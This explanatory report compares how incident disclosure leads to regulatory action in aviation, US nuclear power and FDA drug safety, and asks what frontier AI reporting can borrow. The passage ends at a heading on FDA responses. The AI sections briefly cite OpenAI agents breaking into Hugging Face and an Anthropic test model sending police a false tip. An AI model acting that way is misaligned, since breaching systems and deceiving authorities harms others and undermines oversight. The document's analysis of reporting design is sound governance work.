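# Disclosure regimes that triggered regulatory action, and whether frontier AI reporting has equivalents

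## How a report to a regulator becomes an action

A disclosure regime is a set of rules that requires or invites firms to report specified facts or events to an authority. Nuclear plant operators, drug and medical device makers, airlines and car manufacturers all work under such rules. Their reports regularly lead the authority to inspect a plant, issue a warning, recall a product or ground an aircraft, though sometimes nobody has acted on them.

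On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flown by the US airline JetBlue pitched nose-down for four or five seconds while cruising near Tampa, Florida, before the autopilot corrected it. US authorities notified BEA, the French air accident investigator, which has a public entry on the event, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. On 28 November the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order covering all aircraft of a type with an unsafe condition, which EASA ties to the JetBlue flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed the same day. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) puts the number of US-registered aircraft under the order at 2,007, of which about 550 might need a flight-control computer replaced or modified before they flew again. Worldwide, Airbus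 asked for an update on around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. A fleet-wide action is a measure like this one, which a regulator imposes on every plant, aircraft or product of a type because of a report about one of them.

Governments now want comparable reports from frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models. Fischer and Presta observe in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to report when an AI system breaks out of its bounds. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that inconsistent definitions make the resulting records hard to compare. Lawmakers also face what Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify* (2026). If they act early, they may entrench bad policy, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed.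 Reports are one way to get the missing evidence.

### The steps between event and action

Someone has to detect the event, and the event has to meet a reporting threshold. A named office then has to receive the report by a deadline. Staff sort the report, someone investigates, an official uses a legal power, and someone checks the fix. The process can fail at any step, and early failures are the hardest to see from outside because they leave no report.

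People on board would probably notice an airliner pitching down, but many failures are less obvious. A study of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. The people who notice a problem may also tell someone other than the regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares reporting in nine US industries, cites a European Commission poll on consumer products. Of those who reported a problem, 81 percent told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer, and only 10 percent told a government agency. A regulator therefore depends heavily on what firms pass on.

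Firms must report any event that meets a legal definition, called a reportable event. The reporting threshold is the line in that definition between what firms must report and what they need not. A low threshold overwhelms the staff with reports. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a new criterion for component failures, commenters objected that operators would have to screen every failure and would submit many reports of little or no safety significance. The NRC kept the criterion but narrowed it in its final rule, *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (Federal Register, 2000).

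A badly drafted exemption, by contrast, leads to too little reporting. Some US state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari in which consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in the states that closed this loophole. That is a large effect for a change to one clause, although complaints are only an indirect measure of harm.

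The most important choice is usually whether to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm, so a threshold set at serious injury would have excluded nearly all of them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigation of near misses under a no-blame principle. Frontier AI laws have already had this problem with thresholds. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), by the think tank GovAI.

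The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when the clock starts. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that a model Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that ran from discovery would have covered only the last, short part of that delay. A firm that must report within a day of discovery will know very little about the incident, but giving it a month to investigate can leave the regulator uninformed for that long. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest requiring a quick first notice, which the firm amends once it has investigated.

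The report then has to reach the right regulator. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center receives many kinds of reports and forwards them. Reports of chemical spills go to the environmental regulator, and reports of train accidents go to the railroad regulator. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of them duplicates. This fragmentation makes it hard for anyone to assemble a complete picture.

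Regulators first triage reports, sorting them by seriousness to decide which get further work. Triage can fail because it is too slow, or because staff set a report aside and no outsider ever learns of it. The NRC has tried to fix both problems. Its *Inspection Manual Change Notice 23-036* (2023) gave staff seven days to complete the evaluation they use to decide whether to inspect, and it carried out an auditor's recommendation that the agency publish its non-sensitive decisions.

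Triage can also fail when staff lack a denominator, the amount of use or exposure needed to turn a count of reports into a rate. Thirty reports of a stalling engine would be alarming for a car model with 5,000 vehicles on the road but might be insignificant for one with five million. A denominator helps only if staff also know roughly what share of events gets reported. A study that Wei and Heim cite put that share at 91 percent for collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. In health care, by contrast, CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, found in 2024 that reliance on voluntary reporting meant incidents were missing and analysts could not compare the data.

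Investigators are seldom certain of the cause when regulators must decide whether to act. In the A320 case, Airbus made the preliminary technical assessment itself and identified a computer malfunction as a *possible* contributing factor. The two agencies acted on that assessment. They could do so partly because Airbus cooperated, but regulators cannot count on that, and a firm that investigates itself may stop at a convenient answer. Aviation therefore keeps the airline, the agency that regulates it and the agency that investigates incidents separate. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use.

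An official then needs the power to act. The FAA had to determine that the unsafe condition was "likely to exist or develop on other products of the same type design", which gave it the legal basis to act on 2,007 aircraft rather than one. It also had to find good cause for skipping the usual round of public comment. Some bodies that receive reports have no such power. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, has no regulatory authority, and Wei and Heim count this among the reasons why companies cooperate with it. This arrangement works as long as an agency with the power to act pays attention to the board's work.

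Following up is the last step and the easiest to skip, because by then the firm has promised a repair and public attention has moved on. EASA replaced its A320 order more than seven months later. The new order, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), kept the original requirements, clarified which computers they covered, accepted further versions as safe replacements and clarified the changes that operators must make to their flight manuals. GovAI similarly recommends that AI developers be required to plan how they will fix a failure, and that someone follow up to see that they did.

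### Three purposes of disclosure

The reports discussed so far are meant to let a regulator act. Firms and their staff also report for two other reasons, and rules that suit one purpose can undermine another.

Confidential reporting is meant to help an industry learn. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which aviation workers report things that went wrong. The FAA outsourced it to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Publication, by contrast, informs customers, investors, journalists and rival firms, who may respond long before any official does.

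One regime can serve several of these purposes. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary US federal guidance for AI developers from NIST, NSA and CISA, lists notifying the government and sharing information publicly as separate practices. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of NIST slides from a workshop earlier that year, also distinguishes the continuous exchange of knowledge for collective learning from the formal notification of a designated authority.

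Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems are built for both learning and accountability. The reason is that a firm will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. In a survey of healthcare providers that they cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law shielded the reports from discovery in court. Companies that fear lawsuits may also write less down in the first place, which damages every later step of the chain. Hoefer makes the same point about AI. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company knew and which safeguards fell short, and that information would be at least as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer.

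Secrecy also has drawbacks. An investigator cannot easily follow up an anonymous report, and manufacturers have used confidential settlements and protective orders to keep product defects from the public. Aviation addresses this by running separate channels, with mandatory reports going to the regulator and confidential ones to NASA. This approach does not automatically work in other industries. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a close-call system on the same model, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective.

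### What it means for a report to trigger an action

People mean quite different things when they say a report "triggered" an inspection or a recall, and how much credit the disclosure regime deserves depends on which one they mean.

Regulatory action can follow automatically. US nuclear rules set safety limits on process variables to protect the barriers against a release of radioactivity. Under eCFR's *Technical specifications*, an operator whose reactor exceeds such a limit must shut it down, notify the NRC and keep it shut until the NRC authorises a restart. The event itself compels the shutdown, rather than the report, but the regulator then controls when the plant returns to service.

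A predefined response is a weaker link, an action that the regulator's own rules attach in advance to a class of report or finding and that staff must consider but need not take. The NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023), a chapter of its inspection manual reissued in May 2025, lists such responses. For instance, an operator's significant failure to carry out its emergency plan during a real event is a criterion for a special inspection. Meeting any one criterion is "the basis for considering" the inspection named beside it. Other tables match the estimated risk of reactor core damage to levels of inspection, and the NRC deliberately made the bands overlap to give managers room to choose. Staff may decide against an inspection, but they have to make a decision and record it, which is a real constraint.

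The last kind of response is discretionary, and the report only informs it. The A320 order was discretionary, at least in its decisive step. Neither agency's order cites a rule that requires grounding a fleet after a few seconds of nose-down flight. Officials reviewed Airbus's findings and judged the condition unsafe.

Most real cases are predefined or discretionary responses. Automatic consequences need a threshold that nobody has to interpret, such as a limit on a measured process variable in a reactor, and few failures have one. The claim that a report caused an action needs separate evidence, especially when the response was discretionary. In the A320 case, the FAA states in its order that the pitch-down event prompted it. Often the only evidence is that an inspection followed a report. This is much weaker, because the agency may have been responding to a complaint, a news story or something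 its own inspectors had already found.

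## Event reports from US nuclear power plants

US nuclear plants report most of their serious failures to the NRC twice. Operators telephone the agency within hours of an event, under 10 CFR 50.72, and send a written licensee event report (LER) within 60 days, under 10 CFR 50.73. The licensee is the company that holds the plant's operating licence. Both rules took their modern form in 1983, partly in response to the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the NRC's handbook *Event Report Guidelines* (NUREG-1022). Eighteen months before that accident, an event at another plant had begun in the same way.

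### The 1977 event at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, while the reactor was running at about 9 percent power. The valve was on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. As water escaped, the pressure fell, and emergency pumps started automatically to refill the system. But steam forming elsewhere pushed water into the pressuriser, so its gauge showed a high level. The operators concluded that the reactor had plenty of water and shut the pumps off. About 20 minutes into the event, they noticed the open valve and closed off the line. The fuel was not damaged because the reactor was running at such low power.

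On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors, but this one was running at nearly full power. The operators there also saw a high water level in the pressuriser and cut back the emergency cooling water. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

Several people had recognized the danger before the Three Mile Island accident. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 that the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the NRC had both investigated the Davis-Besse event, but neither had told other operators what to do if it happened to them. More than a year before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had warned colleagues in a memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. James Creswell,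 an NRC inspector who had been pursuing problems at Davis-Besse, was able to present his concerns to two of the agency's commissioners only six days before the accident.

The NRC therefore knew about the event and had looked into it, but no one there had the main job of asking what an event at one plant meant for the others. Later in 1979 the agency created an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data, separate from the staff who licensed and inspected reactors. The office's first director, Carlyle Michelson, had worked out before the accident how a small leak could mislead operators about the water level.

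The NRC's *Licensee Event Report System* (1983) replaced the reporting requirements in each plant's licence with one set for every commercial plant, so that an analysis office could compare the reports. The agency wanted to study trends and find accident precursors, events that could have led to a damaged core if more had gone wrong. It had also considered requiring plants to supply equipment reliability data, which they were already sharing through a voluntary scheme that few of them took seriously. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, took over that scheme in 1981. The NRC dropped its plan on the understanding that participation would improve, but warned that it would regulate if the scheme proved unsatisfactory.

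### What plants must report, and when

The telephone rule has three deadlines. The NRC's *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors* (2000) explains how staff matched each one to how soon the agency might need to act.

| Deadline | Example | Why the NRC wants to know by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency | It may have to activate its own emergency response and alert other agencies |
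| 4 hours | The reactor trips unexpectedly while running | It may want to monitor the event as it develops |
| 8 hours | An ambulance takes a radioactively contaminated person to hospital | It may want to start an inspection within about a day |

A reactor trip, or scram, is a rapid shutdown in which control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. The four-hour class also includes any safety or environmental event that the plant plans to announce in a news release or reports to another government agency. The NRC wants these reports so it can answer questions from a worried public, and the event itself may be minor.

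Calls go to a headquarters operations officer at the NRC's round-the-clock centre. According to the reporting chapter of the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, shift staff generally call if they are unsure whether an event qualifies. They can retract the notification at any time, with an explanation. Staff therefore risk little by over-reporting and don't have to debate the reporting rules while handling an event. In a declared emergency at the "alert" level or higher, the plant must also switch on a data link within an hour, so that the NRC can see reactor pressure, water levels and radiation readings without relying on operators' telephone reports.

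The written report covers a wider range of events. eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* gives the full list, of which these are the main entries:

- a shutdown that the plant's technical specifications required, or operation that they prohibited (these are the detailed operating limits in its licence);
- an unplanned start of certain safety systems, including a reactor trip or the starting of emergency cooling or backup diesel generators;
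- any event or condition that *could have* prevented the plant from shutting down, removing leftover heat, containing radioactivity or limiting an accident;
- a single cause that disabled supposedly independent pieces of safety equipment;
- serious damage to the plant or to one of its main safety barriers;
- a release that exceeded 20 times the applicable concentration limit, averaged over an hour;
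- a fire, storm, toxic gas leak or similar event that actually threatened the plant or seriously hampered its staff.

Near misses easily meet this threshold. Staff can recognise most reportable events without estimating risk, because they can see whether the reactor has tripped or a pump has failed. The rule applies regardless of the significance of the component that started the event, so a plant can't argue that a trip doesn't count because a trivial part caused it.

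The industry objected to reporting every reactor trip. In 1983 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations counted an average of 55 trips a month that the proposed rule would cover, which meant 660 extra reports a year and, at an estimated 100 hours each, about 32 person-years of work. Many commenters agreed that someone should track trips but denied that each one deserved a report. The NRC kept the requirement because it believed that trips often accompany significant disturbances in a plant and that frequent demands on the safety systems are themselves worth knowing about. It also doubted the 100-hour estimate, since plants already had to investigate their trips internally.

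Some criteria leave room for judgement, such as whether a barrier was "seriously degraded" or whether a condition nobody had analysed "significantly degraded plant safety". In 1983 the NRC accepted that engineers would differ over such cases within a reasonable range, and that it would have to be flexible in enforcement. In 2000 it dropped one of the vaguer triggers, a plant being "outside the design basis", because this was producing reports of little safety significance. It also put a single list of safety systems in the rule so that plants would report consistently, although most commenters wanted each plant to report on the systems named in its own safety analysis.

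The required contents make the LER useful beyond the plant that files it. The operator must give the cause of each failure if known, how staff discovered it, what backup equipment was available, any similar past events at the plant and the planned repairs. It must also give the manufacturer and model number of each failed component, which helps NRC engineers find other plants that use the same one. The NRC originally allowed 30 days for the report and now allows 60, which gives the plant time to find a cause after it has reported the urgent information by telephone.

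A second version of the rule has existed since March 2026 in Part 53, a new set of regulations for reactors of any technology, including those not cooled by water. eCFR's *§ 53.1640 Licensee event report system* keeps the 60-day deadline and most of the criteria. A list of water-reactor systems would make little sense for a plant cooled by molten salt, so the new rule refers instead to whatever equipment the plant's own safety analysis classifies as safety-related, which is roughly what the industry had asked for in 2000. Part 53 also omits the standard codes for naming systems and components, which the NRC had insisted on in 1983 so that staff could compare reports from different plants. Both changes are understandable while designs vary this much, but they may make it harder to spot a pattern across the new reactors.

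### From the report to an inspection

NRC staff at headquarters and in the regional offices screen new notifications every working day. Most go no further, and the NRC's *Events Assessment* page describes the vast majority as routine. For the rest, the agency follows the steps in its inspection procedure *Follow-up of Events and Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2025).

Resident inspectors, NRC employees who work at the plant full-time, are usually the first to respond. They go to the control room, read the instruments and logs, and form their own view of what happened. Without them, the regulator would depend on the operator's account when the operator has the most to explain. The inspectors pass the details to managers and risk analysts, who decide whether to send a team.

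That decision follows Management Directive 8.3, the NRC's policy on investigating incidents. Some criteria, such as the emergency-plan failure mentioned earlier, do not involve a risk calculation. For other significant events, analysts use a computer model of the plant to estimate the conditional core damage probability. This is the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and let the core overheat, given the equipment that failed or was out of service. Analysts can have a first estimate ready four to eight hours after they get the relevant information.

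Managers can consider a larger response when the probability is higher. At around one in a million, they can consider a special inspection, the smallest of the three responses. The next level, an augmented inspection team, brings in more specialists. At around one in 10,000, they can consider an incident investigation team, which is for the gravest events. Because these bands overlap and managers must also allow for uncertainty in the estimate, two managers could reasonably choose different responses to the same event.

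The written report arrives weeks later, and inspectors review every one, in order of risk and normally within a year. They check whether it is accurate and complete, whether the repairs address the cause, and whether the plant has considered that the same defect might exist elsewhere. They also follow up on events that a plant may have failed to report and, when appropriate, look into why it retracted a notification. If a written report reveals a violation, the procedure requires inspectors to deal with it.

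### How a finding gets a colour

If the event exposed a failing by the operator, inspectors record the failing as a finding and rate its significance as Green, White, Yellow or Red. For failings that affect the reactor, the rating usually depends on the estimated increase in core damage frequency, which is the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year of operation.

| Colour | Estimated increase per year | Usual response to a single finding |
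|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | The plant fixes the problem under normal inspection |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader extra inspection, including how far the problem extends |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | The most extensive inspection, with orders or other demands possible |

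Take an invented example. A plant tests one of its emergency diesel generators and finds a wiring fault that would have stopped it from running. Records show that a maintenance crew introduced the fault 30 days earlier. The plant's risk model puts the normal core damage frequency at 2 in 100,000 per year, and at 8 in 100,000 per year with that generator unavailable. The difference is 6 in 100,000 per year, but it lasted for only 30 days, so the analyst scales it down:

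(0.00008 − 0.00002) × 30/365 ≈ 0.0000049

That is about 4.9 in a million, which makes the finding White. The NRC would send inspectors to check that the plant understood how the crew made the mistake and had done enough to prevent another. If a test had caught the fault after five days, the figure would have been about 0.8 in a million, and the finding Green. After 100 days it would have been about 16 in a million, or Yellow. The same wiring fault gets a different color depending on how long it goes unnoticed, which is one reason the LER must include dates and the method of discovery.

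The risk estimate is less certain than it looks because it depends on assumptions, such as whether staff could have repaired the generator during a blackout. An operator has a strong incentive to contest these assumptions when the estimate is just over a threshold, and the NRC lets it argue its case before finalising any colour above Green. The NRC uses other criteria for findings about radiation protection, security or emergency planning. Green is by far the most common result. For example, an inspection of the Palisades plant in Michigan that ended in March 2026 produced two Green findings. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026) treated the violations as "non-cited", meaning the company had to fix them but received no formal notice of violation.

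The NRC then enters findings above Green in a table called the Action Matrix, together with performance indicators that plants report every quarter. One indicator is the rate of unplanned trips per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, or about a year of running. A rate above three turns the indicator White, and the NRC responds much as it would to a White finding.

The matrix has five columns, and a plant moves to the right as its problems accumulate. Several White results in the same area can count as much as one Yellow. The NRC does not allow a plant in the last column to operate, because it has lost confidence that the company can run the plant safely. No single colour automatically puts a plant in that column. The other four columns set the NRC's response in advance, so NRC managers would have to justify not sending an extra inspection after a White finding.

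### Warning the other plants

A problem at one reactor may exist at many others, and the NRC has several ways to alert their operators. It often issues information notices, which describe an event and leave operators to decide what to do. A bulletin requests particular actions and requires operators to state in writing, under oath, what they have done or will do. Neither compels a repair, which requires an order or a new regulation. An order can change the terms of every licence it covers, but the NRC rarely issues one to the whole industry.

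The NRC also reviews past events through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The programme began in 1979, a year after an expert group under the physicist Harold Lewis recommended that the agency study precursors. Analysts screen LERs and calculate how likely each serious event was to lead to core damage. They call an event a precursor if the probability was at least one in a million, and a *significant* precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. They usually find several ordinary precursors a year, but they found no significant ones between 2002 and at least 2022.

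This programme can pick up things that the colour ratings miss. A finding requires a failing by the operator, but a lightning strike that disables half a plant's power supplies can be a precursor even though nobody did anything wrong. Analysts also consider everything that was broken at the time, not just the reported fault. But the analysis can take many months, so it is more useful for checking whether the NRC's other methods are working than for stopping an accident. The last significant precursor before that long gap was at Davis-Besse.

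### The cracks at Oconee and the cavity at Davis-Besse

In February 2001 workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found deposits of boric acid on the lid of the Unit 3 reactor vessel. Plants of this type dissolve boron in the cooling water to help control the reaction, so the deposits meant water was leaking out. The leak came from nozzles, the metal tubes that carry the control rods through the lid. Engineers already knew that nozzles could crack lengthwise, which causes a slow leak. At Oconee they found cracks running around the tube. A crack like that can grow until pressure blows the nozzle out of the lid and cooling water escapes through the hole.

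After Oconee's owner reported the cracks, the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01 on 3 August 2001 to every operator of a pressurised water reactor, the type that Oconee uses. The NRC asked operators to assess how vulnerable their nozzles were, based mainly on the age and temperature of the metal. It asked those with the most vulnerable nozzles to inspect them by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. So far the process had worked as the 1979 reformers wanted, with one plant's report leading to a request to all operators of that reactor type in about six months.

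Davis-Besse was among the most vulnerable. FirstEnergy, which by then ran the plant, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002 because stopping earlier would be expensive. NRC staff were unconvinced and drafted an order to close the plant by the end of 2001, but never issued it. After several meetings, the company offered to shut down on 16 February and take some extra precautions until then, and the NRC agreed.

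In early March a repair crew working on one of the nozzles felt it move. Boric acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid beside it, leaving a cavity about the size of a football. Only the stainless steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, was left to hold back the pressure, and it had begun to bulge. If it had burst, the plant would have lost cooling water through a hole in the top of the reactor. The NRC's precursor analysts later put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, taking into account other equipment problems at the plant.

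The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency had also, in effect, required absolute proof of danger before it would close the plant. This was backwards, because the inspection was needed to find out what condition the nozzles were in, and a regulator that demands proof before ordering an inspection will seldom order one. NRC managers disputed the criticism and maintained that their technical judgement had been sound given what they knew at the time.

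Some of the information the NRC had was false. In a 2006 agreement with the US Justice Department, FirstEnergy accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about past inspections of the reactor lid, and it paid $28 million. Accurate answers would probably have made the delay much harder to get. A bulletin depends on honest replies, and the NRC had little time to check these against the plant's records.

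Rust and boric acid had also been clogging air filters inside the reactor building. Staff had to change the filters far more often than normal, and resident inspectors knew about it, but nobody connected the clogging with the lid. An NRC task force on the lessons of Davis-Besse concluded in 2002 that the agency, the company and the industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience from other plants. The NRC had abolished its separate analysis office in 1999 and divided the work among other offices. It's hard to say whether the old office would have made the connection, but the task force described much the same failure that had led the NRC to create that office. The agency later set up an Operating Experience Branch, which still advises inspectors on event reports.

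The colour ratings gave no warning either. Davis-Besse was in the best column of the Action Matrix while the acid was corroding the reactor's lid, because the matrix reflects only problems that somebody has found. The NRC rated the failure Red in 2003, more than a year after the corrosion was discovered.

Still, the Davis-Besse crew was inspecting the nozzles for cracks because Oconee had reported finding some and the NRC had passed the news on. The NRC's bulletin set a deadline but did not specify a consequence for missing it, so any plant that objected could open a negotiation. The NRC closed that gap in February 2003, when it ordered all operators of pressurised water reactors to inspect their vessel lids on a schedule based on how vulnerable each lid was. Operators now had to justify any exception they wanted. Davis-Besse stayed shut until March 2004.

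### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The reporting duties are under review again. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to abolish telephone notifications of nonemergency events. *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (Nuclear News, 2021) reported the agency's decision to consider the proposal. The NRC later drafted a rule that would end only some of these calls and let plants report the remaining events by other means.

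Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, then required the agency to revise its regulations wholesale. A proposal from September 2026 would update the requirements for reporting non-emergency events, clarify those for defects, and cut routine reporting and record-keeping (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The public had until 9 November to comment (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026). *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) lists the final version as due on 31 March 2027. The existing deadlines apply until then.

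There is a reasonable case for fewer calls, since resident inspectors hear about most non-emergency events anyway and many would still be followed by a written report. But that case relies on inspection, which the NRC has already cut. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners voted for a smaller inspection programme. Together with changes from 2025 and a proposal on security, it reduces routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency argues that plants have performed better since the present system began in 2000 and that inspectors should concentrate on the larger risks.

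In the same decision, the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners approved new criteria for judging whether a problem is more than minor. Inspectors apply that test before assigning a colour, so a stricter version would keep some problems out of the Action Matrix. The commissioners kept a team inspection of how well plants identify and fix their own problems, which directly affects whether plants make the repairs they promise in LERs. It will take place every three years, with two inspectors instead of four, and cover one area instead of four, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*.

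Each of these changes may be defensible by itself. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, who hold senior posts on the committees that fund the NRC, are more worried about the combination. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they counted 27 rulemakings under way and asked whether anyone had assessed their cumulative effect on safety. They also asked how the agency would detect "reduced regulatory visibility" and what level of performance would lead it to restore a requirement it had dropped.

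## Side-effect reports for medicines and devices at the FDA

NRC inspectors review every written event report from a nuclear plant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, gets millions of reports a year, so its staff mostly look for patterns. A pattern often appears long before anyone can explain it, so the FDA has to decide whether to warn people about a danger that may not exist.

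### What drug companies must report

A drug company must report a serious and unexpected side effect to the FDA within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* defines both terms. An event is serious if the patient dies, is at immediate risk of dying, is hospitalized or kept in hospital longer, suffers lasting disability, or has a baby with a birth defect. An event that needs treatment to prevent one of those outcomes can also count. An event is unexpected if it isn't on the drug's current label. For example, liver tissue death is unexpected if the label lists only hepatitis, because it is more severe.

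A company must usually report any adverse event associated with its drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". This keeps the company from deciding whether the drug was to blame, the judgement it would be most tempted to get wrong. For studies it runs after approval, however, it must send a 15-day report only if it sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. A report doesn't count as an admission that the drug did harm, which reduces the fear of lawsuits that makes firms in other industries reluctant to report.

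The company must then investigate and pass on anything new within 15 days of learning it. Other side effects, including minor ones and serious ones already on the label, go into periodic reports, due every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year after that. Drug trials often include only a few thousand people, so rare side effects tend to appear once a drug is on sale, when reports are due most often. If a company doesn't report, the FDA may withdraw its approval of the drug.

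These duties begin only when somebody tells the company about a side effect. Doctors, pharmacists and patients can report to the manufacturer or directly to the FDA through its MedWatch programme, but for most drugs they are not required to. Mandatory reporting by companies therefore relies on people volunteering the information first.

From 2012 the FDA kept the reports on medicines in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). On 11 March 2026 it replaced FAERS with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to cover everything the agency regulates, from vaccines to pet food. At the launch, the FDA said it received about six million reports a year across seven databases, which together cost $37 million a year to run. AEMS publishes reports in real time, while FAERS published them quarterly, so outside researchers should be able to spot problems sooner, although the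 new system does not make the reports more complete.

### How a signal emerges

A safety signal is a possible new link between a medical product and a harm, suggested by reports. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* quotes an international definition that requires only that the link be likely enough "to justify verificatory action".

A standard way to look for signals is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). The analyst takes all the reports about one drug and works out what share of them mention a particular side effect. The analyst then does the same for all other drugs and divides the first share by the second:

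PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that mention both the drug and the side effect, *b* is the number of other reports about the drug, and *c* and *d* are the same two counts for all other drugs.

For example, *Post-marketing safety signal profile of mavacamten*, a study of a heart medicine, found 2,933 FAERS reports about that drug between 2022 and 2025 and 4,511,557 about everything else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of the mavacamten reports and 9,000 of the others mentioned a severe skin reaction.

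| | Mention the reaction | Do not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mavacamten | 30 (*a*) | 2,903 (*b*) | 2,933 |
| All other drugs | 9,000 (*c*) | 4,502,557 (*d*) | 4,511,557 |

PRR = (30 ÷ 2,933) ÷ (9,000 ÷ 4,511,557) ≈ 5.1

The reaction would make up about five times as large a share of the reports for mavacamten as for other drugs. If the shares had been equal, about six mavacamten reports would have mentioned it instead of 30. This invented case would easily meet a common rule of thumb, which flags a drug and side effect for further work if the ratio of the shares is at least two, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests that the excess isn't just chance.

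Someone then has to read the reports. Companies must give the dose, the dates of treatment, the patient's other medicines, and whether the problem went away when the patient stopped the drug and came back when they restarted it. A few cases in which the problem came back can be more persuasive than a high ratio.

The PRR can't show how dangerous a drug is, because the formula doesn't include how many people took the drug. The PRR would be 5.1 whether that number was 10,000 or a million. The same missing denominator would affect counts of AI failures just as much.

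The ratio can also change without any change in risk. Suppose a news story prompted 3,000 more people to report that mavacamten made them feel sick. The 30 skin reactions would be a smaller share of the drug's reports, and the PRR would fall from 5.1 to about 2.5. Reports can also reflect the illness rather than the drug. People who take a heart medicine already have heart disease, so many will develop heart trouble whatever the drug does.

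Under-reporting makes side-effect reports harder to interpret. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 percent, meaning that only about one side effect in 17 reached a reporting system. Analysts can't simply correct for this, because the rate is not the same for every drug. People are more likely to report a side effect that is alarming or that they have just read about, so reports may double only because a drug is getting more attention.

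It's also much easier to generate signals than to check them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Marketing Pharmacovigilance of Canakinumab from the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)*, ran four statistical methods on the reports for a single anti-inflammatory drug and got 71 signals. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for detailed follow-up studies of 56 suspected reactions that other researchers had published after this kind of analysis, but found none.

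### What the FDA can do about a signal

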